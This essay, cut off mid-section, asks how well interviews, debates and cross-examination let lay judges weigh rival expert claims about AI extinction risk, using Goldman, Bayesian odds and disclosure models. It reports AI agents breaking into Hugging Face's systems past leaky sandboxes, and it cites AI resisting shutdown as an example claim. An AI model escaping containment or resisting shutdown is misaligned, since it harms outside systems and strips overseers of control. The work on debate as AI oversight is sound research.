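# Debate, cross-examination and long interviews as tests of expert claims about AI risk

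## The three formats and what it means to test a claim

Leading AI researchers disagree about whether AI could kill most or all of humanity. Most people hear this disagreement in long interviews, staged debates or, rarely, questioning under oath. Each of these is a *format*, a set of rules for a public exchange that determines who asks, who answers, who may object, for how long, and who judges. The people watching are mostly *lay judges*, who must decide between expert claims without the expertise to check them directly.

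In the autumn of 2026, lay judges heard experts make conflicting claims about AI risk. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and accused such companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed him, and in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) put the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Three weeks later Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, told a reporter that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human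 extinction*).

A listener who hears both men cannot check either one's claim. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem, in which two putative experts contradict each other and the novice has no opinion of her own that she trusts enough to settle the dispute. Goldman divided what experts say into esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot assess, and exoteric ones, which she may be able to look up. Whether anyone can control a system smarter than its makers is an esoteric question, but a listener could look up whether LeCun runs an AI company. Goldman also noted that novices vary in how much contact they have with the experts. At one extreme they get only a conclusion with no support, such as a percentage in a headline, and at the other they watch a full debate.

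### The formats

In a *long interview*, one guest explains their views for an hour or more with no opponent present. In an *adversarial debate*, two sides argue for opposing answers to a set question before a judge or audience. In *cross-examination*, an opponent asks the questions, controls the topics and presses for short, definite answers.

Cross-examination has the most exact rules, because courts wrote them down. Under Rule 611 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge controls the questioning to make it "effective for determining the truth", avoid wasting time and protect witnesses from harassment. The questioner should keep to what the witness has already testified about and to matters affecting the witness's credibility. Cross-examiners may ordinarily ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("You never tested that, did you?"), as the older wording in Justia's *2010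 US Code* (2010) makes explicit.

| | Long interview | Adversarial debate | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | Host, often steered by the guest | Organiser sets one question; the sides choose their points | The opponent |
| Opponent present | No | Yes | Yes, and asking |
| Can a speaker evade an answer? | Easily, if the host moves on | Often, though the opponent can point it out | With difficulty: the questioner can repeat the question and a judge can order an answer |
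| Time per point | As long as host and guest like | A few minutes | Seconds per answer, many questions per point |
| Who judges | Each viewer, privately | Audience or appointed judge | Jury or judge; at a hearing, legislators and the public |
| Do speakers answer for earlier statements? | Only if the host has done the reading | If the opponent raises them | Routinely |

One sentence from LeCun's interview shows what an opponent might add. He was dismissing a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside systems, including a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. An opponent in the room could have asked whether anyone had told the agents to attack Hugging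 Face. A cross-examiner would have insisted on a yes or no and kept asking until he gave one. A questioner could also ask Hubinger, who gave his estimate in a social media post, what evidence would have made it 5% or 20%.

Many real exchanges combine features of more than one format. A host who argues back brings some of a debate's pressure into an interview, but seldom has the guest's technical knowledge. A moderated panel brings opponents together, but the moderator asks the questions. Undark's 2024 podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* deliberately combined formats. Its host interviewed two guests separately, then brought them together to look for common ground, with no winner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, described AI systems taking over AI research and soon afterwards reaching AGI, which the guests defined as AI able to do every economically valuable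 task. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, replied that all of this was possible but unlikely.

Kokotajlo then asked for a number, and Narayanan gave at most 1% for AGI by 2029 or 2030. Kokotajlo's own figure was 50% by the end of 2027. When Kokotajlo asked whether "possible" had meant one in a million rather than one in ten, Narayanan said maybe 1%. A listener who heard only "possible" would have thought the two men agreed far more than they did. Kokotajlo corrected that impression with a brief cross-examination in a friendly conversation, and as the rival he had the most reason to want a precise answer.

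Opposition can also come later and in a different venue. After Coxon appeared on television with the presenter Anderson Cooper, the AI researcher Gary Marcus published a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), in his newsletter. Marcus could write at whatever length he wanted, but Coxon was not there to answer, and many of Cooper's viewers presumably never saw the rebuttal.

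### Informing, persuading, discriminating

People who praise an interview or a debate tend to confuse three aims. The first is to inform the audience of what the speakers believe and why. The second is to persuade, which means changing opinions in any direction. The third, and the only one that tests a claim, is to separate true claims from false ones, so that the audience ends up trusting the true ones more.

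A format can inform and persuade an audience without bringing it closer to the truth. A fluent speaker with a false theory, given two hours and no opponent, may teach the audience the theory accurately and convince them of it. At the end of the Undark episode, the co-host Anna Rothschild said she was perhaps slightly more scared than before and felt like a better-informed citizen. By her account, the episode persuaded her a little and informed her a good deal. We can't tell from this whether her view became more accurate, which matters because the two guests' forecasts were at least fifty-fold apart. Polling an audience before and after a debate has the same limit, since it measures how many people changed their minds but not whether their new views are closer to the truth.

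### Sensitivity, skepticism and calibration

Psychologists who study courts faced this problem years ago when they asked how jurors' trust should change after an expert explains how eyewitnesses go wrong. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* recounts how Cutler and colleagues distinguished three possible outcomes. The expert's testimony may have no effect, it may make jurors more skeptical of every witness however good the viewing conditions, or it may make them more sensitive to what separates a good witness from a bad one. The same distinction applies to any challenge to any expert.

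*Sensitivity* is how much higher a judge rates sound testimony than flawed testimony. The *skepticism effect* is a drop in the judge's trust in both. In an invented example, a lay judge scores testimony from 0 to 100 and, before any challenge, gives the sound expert 70 and the flawed one 60.

| | Sound testimony | Flawed testimony | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| After: skepticism only | 55 | 45 | 10 |
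| After: sensitivity | 70 | 40 | 30 |

In the skepticism row, the challenge lowers both experts' scores by 15 points, so the judge can't tell them apart any better than before. Someone who saw only the flawed expert's score fall from 60 to 45 would think the questioning had worked. Checking whether it did requires challenging sound testimony in the same way and seeing how its score changes.

The gap matters more than the level, which can mislead in either direction. Suppose the judge believes anything that scores above 50. Before the skepticism-only challenge she believes both experts, and afterward she believes only the sound one, which looks like progress. If her threshold is 60 instead, the same challenge does damage, because she goes from believing only the sound expert to believing neither. Her discernment is the same in both cases, and only the threshold differs. In mock-jury experiments,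 Levett and Kovera's *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* found general skepticism after an opposing expert testified, while *Individual versus group decision making* reports greater sensitivity after cross-examination that exposed real flaws.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who says "80% sure" about fifty claims, forty of which turn out true, is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is separate from sensitivity. If half of all claims are true, a listener who answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish true claims from false ones. A listener can also rank every sound claim above every flawed one and still be far too confident in all of them.

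### What a win is worth

When a claim survives hard questioning, how much a listener's confidence in it should change depends on a *likelihood ratio*: the probability that the claim would survive if it were true, divided by the probability that it would survive if it were false.

new odds = old odds × P(survives | true) ÷ P(survives | false)

If true claims survive questioning 80% of the time and false ones 60%, surviving multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4/3. A listener who began at even odds would end at a probability of about 57%, and one who began at 10% would end at about 13%. The listener learns very little, even though the speaker has visibly won. She would learn more from a loss, because true claims fail 20% of the time and false ones 40%, so failure would take even odds to 1:2, or about 33%.

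Harsher questioning makes survival stronger evidence only if it reduces the survival rate of false claims by a larger proportion than that of true ones. If a harsher questioner halves both rates, to 40% for true claims and 30% for false ones, the ratio is still 4:3. Failure is now barely evidence, since 60% of true claims fail and so do 70% of false ones. This is the skepticism effect again. If the questioner instead leaves true claims at 80% but lets only 10% of false ones through, the survival ratio rises to 8:1.

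Repetition helps only if the tests are independent. If a claim survived eight independent tests, and each survival favored it by 4:3, even odds would rise to about 10:1. Eight questions from one interviewer on one evening provide much less evidence than that, because they may all touch the same weak spot or all miss it.

Goldman's account of debate fits these numbers. He thought that when one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, a novice has some evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the first has superior expertise. He was warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Such polish raises the survival rate of false claims toward that of true ones, which brings the ratio of the two rates closer to 1.

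### Why AI risk is a hard case

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are weak when the question is AI extinction risk.

Credentials do not help an outsider choose between Hinton and LeCun. Agreement among experts seems a better guide, and Forlini notes that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 award, only LeCun is not deeply concerned. But Goldman cautioned against simply counting how many experts agree, because a guru's devoted followers would have agreed with him whatever he said, so their agreement adds nothing to his own opinion. LeCun makes roughly this accusation when he says that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism,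 a philosophical movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. An outsider cannot easily tell how many of the worried researchers reached their view independently.

People on every side of the argument have interests that could affect what they say. When Hubinger posted his estimate, Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that some took the post for fear marketing. Coxon, however, had left two months before his shares would have vested and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The same article reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" while his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*,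 reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models, systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave, for industrial customers. LeCun therefore has a commercial reason to think that the companies building today's chatbots are on the wrong track. Ignoring everyone with a stake would leave few people to listen to, and a stake does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to examine the claim more closely.

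Track records are the worst of the five, because so many of the claims are forecasts that can't yet be checked. Some will be. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2027, and Narayanan gave at most 1%. If it arrives by then, the result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 50:1, and if it does not, the result will favour Narayanan by about 2:1. Forecasts of extinction are harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival is only weak evidence against it. Hubinger's estimate gave a little under a 90% chance that people will still be alive in 2036, and LeCun's view implies something near 100%, so a decade of survival would move the odds between them by only about 10:9 in LeCun's favour.

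Even the meaning of the numbers is unsettled. According to Axios, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten estimate from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Asking whether a figure is well calibrated makes no sense until someone has established which of these the speaker meant.

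The arguments themselves remain, but most of their premises are esoteric, and some speakers never state them. Marcus complains that Coxon has not made explicit how a superintelligent machine would get from wanting power to killing every last person. Marcus also usefully distinguishes what people at the two companies believe from whether those beliefs are true. Coxon spent about three years inside the companies and can speak to what people there believe, and Hubinger's post corroborates him. Marcus thinks lab employees have no special authority on whether the beliefs are true. What they believe is an ordinary question of fact, which a questioner with access to internal messages and former colleagues could settle this year. What happened in a given incident, what a company promised, and what a speaker said in an earlier interview are questions of the same kind. On extinction itself, a questioner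 can find out what a speaker's forecast is based on and whether the speaker will say what would change it.

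## Why an opponent should help a lay judge, and when the argument fails

The case for confronting an expert with an opponent rests on three premises:

1. People who argue for a claim tend to leave out its weak points.
2. An opponent has the motive and the knowledge to expose them.
3. A lay judge can recognize a weakness once someone has exposed it.

If all three premises hold, someone who hears both an expert and an opponent should judge the expert's claim better than someone who hears a *lone advocate*, an expert who argues for one answer unopposed. Experimenters have compared the two set-ups directly, and the premises suggest where to expect a difference.

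### What speakers leave out

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economic theory paper, gives the examples of an academic who would never fabricate results but may present them selectively, and a journalist who leaves out unfavorable facts about his favorite candidate.

Speakers also leave things out without meaning to. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince other people and to assess other people's arguments. If they are right, people should be good at finding support for their own views, poor at finding objections to them, and much better at finding objections to other people's views. Much of the evidence they review fits this prediction. In one task, people try to guess the rule behind a series of three numbers (2,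 4, 6) by proposing other series and hearing whether these obey it. Even when told to try to disprove their own guess, fewer than one in ten managed to. When the guess came from somebody else, more people tried to disprove it, and they gave it up more readily.

In other studies from their review, researchers asked people to defend an opinion, such as what causes children to fail at school, to an experimenter who never challenged them. The arguments were shallow and seldom anticipated an objection. People who had to debate a topic argued better about it afterward. Mercier and Sperber's explanation is that people have no reason to look for a better argument when nobody challenges the one they gave. A guest in a long interview with a friendly host is in much the same position. If the guest's arguments are thin, a listener can't tell whether there are no better ones or nobody asked for them,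 so the lack of an opponent can hurt a sound claim as well as protect a weak one.

The psychologist Jonathan Evans questioned the evolutionary story in his reply, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011). He agreed that people often construct arguments for answers they have already reached by intuition, but he held that reasoning, whatever it first evolved for, now also supports reflective thought and decisions about consequences. On his view, some experts will search honestly for flaws in their own case. The premise still holds because it describes only a tendency, and an audience would still have to work out which experts had searched honestly.

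### What an opponent adds

The classic source for the second premise is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that human judgment deserves trust only because discussion and experience can correct it, and that experience is not enough by itself because people have to argue about what the facts mean. He wrote that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody takes up the invitation, or somebody tries and fails, he thought we are still far from certain but have done the best we can.

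Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and argues for them as hard as they can, not just from their own teachers with the refutations attached. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote in the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*. By that standard, a podcast host who reads out a critic's objection so that the guest can dismiss it has not supplied an opponent. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In morals, politics and "the business of life", he thought, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in explaining away whatever seems to favor its rivals.

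Experiments suggest that people are much better at testing a claim when they want it to be false. In the Wason selection task, a standard puzzle in the psychology of reasoning, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people get it right. One group of researchers reworded the rule as a stereotype about a group of people. Participants who belonged to the group and found the stereotype unflattering had a reason to look for cards that could disprove it. More than half of them answered correctly, compared with fewer than 20% of the others.

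Mercier and Sperber call the resulting arrangement a division of cognitive labor. Each person looks for arguments on one side, the others test them, and the group covers more ground than if everyone tried to examine every possibility alone. They say this requires participants who disagree, share an interest in the truth and are willing to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Two people debating before a voting audience may not share that interest. Mill conceded that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse, because they reject a truth all the more violently when it comes from an enemy, but he thought the collision of opinions still helps "the calmer and more disinterested bystander".

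An opponent's knowledge is harder to guarantee than their motive. A critic from outside an AI company may badly want to find the flaw in its safety claims but have no access to the tests that would reveal it. An organizer may also choose an opponent for fluency or fame rather than knowledge.

An opponent can help by agreeing, too. In his paper on choosing between experts, Goldman worked out when a second expert's agreement should count for anything. The condition is

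P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

Under Goldman's test, another expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the claim when it is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted followers fail this test, and so does an admirer who agrees only 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady objects that experts who aren't independent do sometimes add weight, and that Goldman's proof that they don't needs an illegitimate assumption. But Coady agrees that simply counting experts is often a bad idea, and an opponent's concession passes even Goldman's strict test, because someone looking for faults is more likely to grant a true point than a false one. So a listener learns more when a skeptic such as Arvind Narayanan concedes part of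 Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast than when another worried researcher endorses all of it.

### What a listener can recognize

The third premise is the weakest for AI risk, though laboratory studies support it. Mercier and Sperber cite a study in which students heard strong or weak arguments for introducing a new final exam. The strong arguments persuaded students much more if the exam would apply to them. When people attempt the card puzzle in groups instead of alone, the success rate rises from about 10% to about 80%. Transcripts show that most people gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so they were not just copying the cleverest member.

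All of those people could check the correction for themselves, because anyone can see that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule once somebody points it out. But rebuttals are often as hard for a lay listener to evaluate as the claims they answer. Suppose one AI researcher says that a training method has removed a model's tendency to deceive, and a second replies that the test used could not have detected the tendency. A listener who couldn't evaluate the claim can't evaluate the reply either, or the first researcher's response to it.

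In a footnote, Goldman distinguishes two ways a statement can be esoteric. A novice may not understand the words, or she may understand them but have no way to check whether the statement is true. An interviewer can fix the first problem by asking for plain English. But a novice who already understands the claim "Advanced AI systems will resist being switched off" still can't check it, however clearly an expert explains it. Goldman adds that even a novice who accepts an expert's evidence may be unable to tell how strongly it supports the conclusion.

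What remains is inference from the performance. Goldman calls this indirect justification and splits it into two steps. The listener infers from the way the exchange went that one expert knows more, and then infers that the one who knows more is probably right. Each step loses something. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one of two experts is right, that the better informed of the two wins the exchange 70% of the time, and that the better informed is right 70% of the time whoever wins. The winner is then right with probability

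0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If debating skill muddies the exchange, so that the better-informed expert wins only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 54%.

Speaking skill does make debate harder for a lay judge to assess. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's demeanor is an especially bad guide where people pay well for an impressive one, as litigants do in adversarial courts. Goldman's own indicator, whether an expert has answered every objection, is meant to be more reliable. But he calls the rebuttals "ostensible" because a novice can tell that an expert gave an answer without knowing whether it was any good. A speaker can also exploit this indicator by raising ten poor objections in three minutes, since an opponent with three minutes to reply will leave several unanswered.

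An opponent helps a lay judge most by exposing a weakness that anyone can see, such as a missing number or a contradiction with an earlier interview. When Kokotajlo got Narayanan to replace "possible" with "maybe 1%", listeners could tell that the answer had changed without knowing anything about machine learning.

An opponent can also help make a claim checkable later. Goldman's example of such a claim is that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people can't assess it today, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. Goldman thought past predictions of this kind might be a novice's best evidence. A juror can't look up a witness's record during a trial, but an opponent can present it. The opponent can also press for a date and a definition, so that people can score a forecast about AI in a year or two. Both are useful partly because experts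 explain away their failures. Mercier and Sperber cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts did this with their failed predictions.

All this assumes a listener who has not already taken sides. In a 1979 experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The studies used almost identical methods and reached opposite results, and people consistently rated the one they disagreed with as much more poorly conducted. In later work on political opinions, the most knowledgeable people were the most likely to hold their original views more strongly after encountering contrary arguments, because they could think of more counterarguments. An opponent may only give listeners like these more to argue against.

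### What the invitation tells people

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy raises an objection that applies even if the opponent performs perfectly. He starts from *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone formed a belief rather than about the subject of the belief. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one works out that each owes £34 while the other gets £36. The disagreement alone should make both less confident, though neither has learned anything new about the prices.

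An invitation to speak is higher-order evidence too. When a university or a prestigious event chooses one person from many possible speakers, it vouches for that person's competence and sincerity. Someone who speaks from a soapbox gets no such credit. Levy argues that a rebuttal can't take this credit away, because it addresses what the speaker said and not the fact that a respected institution invited them. Learning that the speaker is the dean's cousin or gave the university a large donation would take it away. In a journal article from the same year, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, he concludes that hosts may reasonably decline to invite a speaker when the invitation would be misleading evidence.

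Staging a debate also suggests that the question is open. In a reply to a reader, Levy pointed out that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just so they could say the debates had taken place. They can even win, since winning depends as much on presentation as on substance. He granted that refusing to debate is also risky, because excluded speakers can cite their exclusion as a sign that they tell the truth and the establishment fears them.

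Levy's argument counts against a debate on AI risk only if the organizer already has good reason to think that one side is wrong. No organizer has such a reason on extinction, where Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, so a debate that presents the question as open is accurate. On a narrower question, such as whether AI agents have ever broken into outside systems, the evidence strongly favors one side, and two evenly matched speakers would make it seem balanced. *Not up for debate*, an article on no-platforming in universities, warns against deciding whether to refuse a platform solely by whether a question is settled. It identifies reasons connected with knowledge for refusing a platform on some unsettled questions, and reasons against refusing one on some settled ones.

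The objection doesn't favor interviews over debates, because a two-hour conversation on a famous podcast gives the same credibility to the guest, with nobody there to dispute what the guest says. If Levy is right, the host should guard against a misleading invitation by explaining how it chose the speakers and who paid.

### When silence is evidence

Economists have modeled the case for opposition, which makes it possible to say how much an opponent helps a judge. In a *disclosure* model, the people trying to persuade the judge can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

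A company's expert claims that a new AI system is safe to release. The probability that a damaging fact exists, such as a failed internal test, is 0.6 if the claim is false and 0.1 if it is true, since even safe systems sometimes fail a test. The judge initially considers the claim equally likely to be true or false.

Suppose the judge hears only the company's expert, who would never mention a failed test. The expert would stay silent whether or not there had been one, so the judge learns nothing from the silence and her belief stays at 50%.

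Now add a perfect opponent, who always finds the fact if it exists and always produces it. The opponent will have nothing to produce for 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If he is silent, the judge's belief should rise to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%

If he produces the failed test, it should fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%.

An opponent who misses the failed test half the time is much less useful. He produces it for 5% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so he is silent for 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones. His silence raises the judge's belief in the claim only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. When he does find the failed test, it is as strong evidence as before.

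| Who else speaks | Belief after silence | Belief after disclosure | Average belief in true claims | Average belief in false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | Never happens | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect opponent | 69% | 14% | 64% | 36% |
| Opponent who misses half | 58% | 14% | 55% | 45% |
| Opponent whose allegations nobody can check | Never happens | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The judge's sensitivity is the gap between the last two columns. A perfect opponent raises it from zero to about 28 points, and an opponent who misses half the facts raises it to about 11. Part of the gain comes from sound claims benefiting when the opponent has nothing to say against them, which a listener who remembers only the dramatic disclosures will overlook.

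The judge also needs to know how good the opponent is. If she assumes the opponent who misses half the facts is perfect, his silence leaves her 69% confident when only 58% is warranted, so the debate itself makes her overconfident. This risk is considerable in a real debate, where an opponent with a few minutes per point may not mention a weakness because he lacks time or never had access to the test results.

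In 1998 the economist Hyun Song Shin compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who relies on her own information. The adversarial procedure did better in his model, even when the arbitrator knew as much, on average, as each party. The advantage came from placing the burden of proof on the party likely to be better informed, so that if neither side produces evidence on a point, the arbitrator holds that against that party. Likewise, if a company and an outside critic argue about how a model behaved in the company's tests and neither produces the results, a listener should hold that against the company.

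### When a judge can do without an opponent

The lone expert's silence was uninformative above because the expert could not prove that no failed test existed. Suppose the company could publish a complete, verifiable audit. A shrewd judge would expect a company with a clean audit to publish it, so her belief would go to 69% if it did and to 14% if it didn't, since she would conclude that a failed test existed. She would reach the same belief as if she had heard a perfect opponent, even with no opponent present.

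This is why Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary, but only if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want. A naive listener who hears no mention of an audit doesn't think about it and stays at 50%.

Even a shrewd judge has trouble if she doesn't know what the speaker knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller keeps quiet after a bad result, and buyers can't tell whether the test was bad or inconclusive. In the AI example, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the company has a conclusive audit. The company then stays silent for 55% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Silence lowers the judge's belief in the claim to 41% instead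 of 14%, so her uncertainty about the audit helps a company with a bad result.

Most people who watch interviews about AI are in a worse position than that. They don't know which tests a company could have run, and many won't think to ask. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between opposing parties is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge either. It can replace sophistication and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the judge is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. Otherwise, the judge needs both competition and what Milgrom and Roberts call "a sophisticated skepticism". A sophisticated skeptic asks what each party would have shown her if it had the evidence, and lowers her trust only where something is missing, whereas in the skepticism effect trust in everyone falls.

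Opposed interests are less common in AI debates than they look. Two employees of rival companies may disagree about the odds of extinction yet both keep quiet about a weakness in the testing methods their companies share. Two people who both expect AI to become vastly more capable than humans, and differ only on whether anyone can control it, are unlikely to challenge that expectation. LeCun, however, has a stake in a rival technology, which gives him a strong reason to challenge claims about where chatbots are heading. An organizer who wants to test a particular claim would do well to ask who would gain if it turned out to be false.

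### Who does the digging

In the examples so far, the evidence is already available, but someone has to find it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an institution might want two partisans instead of one neutral investigator.

The difficulty arises when nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so pay can depend only on the final decision. In a simplified example, a regulator can loosen a rule, tighten it or leave it alone. One line of research finds a reason to loosen it half the time, and another finds a reason to tighten it half the time. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the rule stays as it is. The regulator pays the investigator a bonus whenever the rule changes.

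An investigator who pursues a single line of research earns the bonus half the time. One who pursues both earns it only when exactly one succeeds, which is also half the time, so the second line adds work without making the bonus more likely. An investigator who has already found a reason to loosen the rule has even less incentive to look for a reason to tighten it, because finding one would lose the investigator the bonus, and the easiest thing would be to hide it. If the regulator hires two advocates and pays each only when the decision goes that advocate's way, each has a reason to search, because an advocate who finds nothing never wins and one who searches wins at least a quarter of the time.

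The drawback is that each advocate now wants to hide whatever hurts his own side, and the regulator relies on the rival to find it. Relying on the rival is reasonable only if the rival can investigate too. In a dispute over an AI company's unreleased system, a critic without access can't run any of the tests the company can.

### When nobody can check

The argument so far assumes that nobody can forge evidence. Suppose instead that the opponent can allege that the company's system failed a test, that nobody can check, and that he faces no penalty for making it up. If he wants the judge to reject the claim, he will make the allegation every time, whether the claim is true or false. The judge's belief therefore stays at 50%, the same as with no opponent.

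Even a fallible check restores some of the value. If an independent fact-checker confirms 80% of genuine failures and wrongly confirms 10% of invented ones, the fact-checker will confirm the allegation for 17% of true claims and 52% of false ones. Confirmation lowers the judge's confidence in the claim to about 25%, and a failure to confirm raises it to about 63%. These changes come entirely from the fact-checker's result, not from the opponent's eloquence.

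Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that people can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, such talk can still carry some information. Suppose an expert knows how worried people ought to be about AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. She wants people to be 0.1 more worried than they should be, and they know this. If they took her number at face value, she would add 0.1 to it. If they subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2, and so on, so precise numbers cannot be credible.

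Listeners can believe the expert if her message is vague. In the most informative outcome the model allows, she says "low" when the right level is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Listeners settle on the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right level is exactly 0.3, she wants them to be at 0.4, which is halfway between those two points, so she has no reason to prefer one message over the other. If she wanted people to be 0.25 or more above the right level, nothing she said would convey any information. An expert with a small bias can therefore credibly convey roughly what the right level is, but not a precise figure. Listeners to AI researchers face a harder problem, because they may not know how large a speaker's bias is or which way it runs.

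Hearing more experts doesn't reliably help. Thordal-Le Quement modeled a listener who consults experts one at a time, with each consultation taking some effort. Some experts are honest and others want to push the listener as far as possible in one direction, but the listener can't tell them apart. The biased experts imitate the honest ones so that the listener will stop looking. As a result, the listener can be worse off when more experts are available, when consulting them takes less effort, and even when they are more trustworthy on average. Someone who listens to separate podcast interviews until a guest seems reasonable is in roughly this position.

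A statement is more credible when the speaker would lose something by making a false one. Jacob Coxon gave up shares by resigning when he did, which makes it more likely that he believes what he says about the danger, but not much more likely that the danger is real, since he would have given up the same shares if he were sincere but mistaken.

### Which claims about AI risk fit the models

| Claim | Is there evidence a listener could check? | What an opponent can do |
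|---|---|---|
| What a speaker said earlier, or what a company promised | Yes, on the public record | Produce it; silence is informative if the opponent has prepared |
| Whether anyone told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face | Yes, but the companies hold the instructions and logs | Little without access, except demand them |
| How a system performed in a company's own safety tests | Yes, if the company publishes complete results | Point out missing tests; hold the company's silence against it |
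| AGI will arrive by the end of 2027 | Not until then | Fix a definition and get odds from both sides now |
| AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | No | Ask which checkable facts the number depends on |
| A superintelligent machine would want power and kill everyone to get it | No, but the steps of the argument are open to view | Find the missing step |

The claims at the top of the table come closest to meeting the conditions of the disclosure models. A recording or a published promise is hard to forge and easy to find, and an opponent who wants to discredit the speaker has a strong reason to produce it. But these claims are mostly about people and companies, and a speaker caught in a contradiction may still be right about AI.

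Claims about incidents and test results meet some of the conditions. The evidence exists and a third party could verify it, but one side holds most of it. A critic could have quickly confirmed or refuted LeCun's statement about the agents with the logs, but could only have raised a doubt without them. So for these claims, requiring the company to hand over its records would help the audience more than a better debater would.

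A listener has almost no way to check an expert's probability of extinction. An opponent who replies that the true figure is 0.1% adds a second number that can't be checked, and a listener who splits the difference gives an advantage to whoever named the more extreme one. If Evan Hubinger, asked what lies behind his "greater than 10 percent", named particular experimental results, those results could be tested like any other evidence, but the step from the results to the number would remain his own judgment.

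Arguments fit neither model well. The speaker lays an argument out in public, unlike a hidden document, but it can have a gap the speaker has never noticed. An opponent can point out the gap, as Gary Marcus did when he complained that Coxon's argument was missing a step. A lay listener can confirm that the step is missing without expertise. But if Coxon then fills the gap with a claim about how advanced systems pursue their goals, the listener is back to judging which of the two men sounds as if he knows.

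## Experiments comparing opposed experts with a lone advocate

In several recent experiments, some lay judges heard two experts argue for opposite answers, while others heard a lone advocate. The researchers wanted to know whether people could use debates to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Like podcast listeners, the judges had to decide whether to believe an expert they couldn't check, so the results also show how much an opponent helps.

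### The design

The judge gets a question with one right answer and one wrong one. In most versions, the experts can consult a text or a set of sources that the judge can't see. In a debate, each expert defends one of the answers. In the other condition, which experimenters call consultancy, a single expert defends a randomly assigned answer, even if it is wrong. The judge can usually question the experts, and at the end picks an answer and reports their confidence in it.

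The comparison is informative because lone advocates are assigned the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes them therefore does no better than one who guesses, whereas the same judge would get every question right if advocates always defended the truth.

### Judges who couldn't read the story

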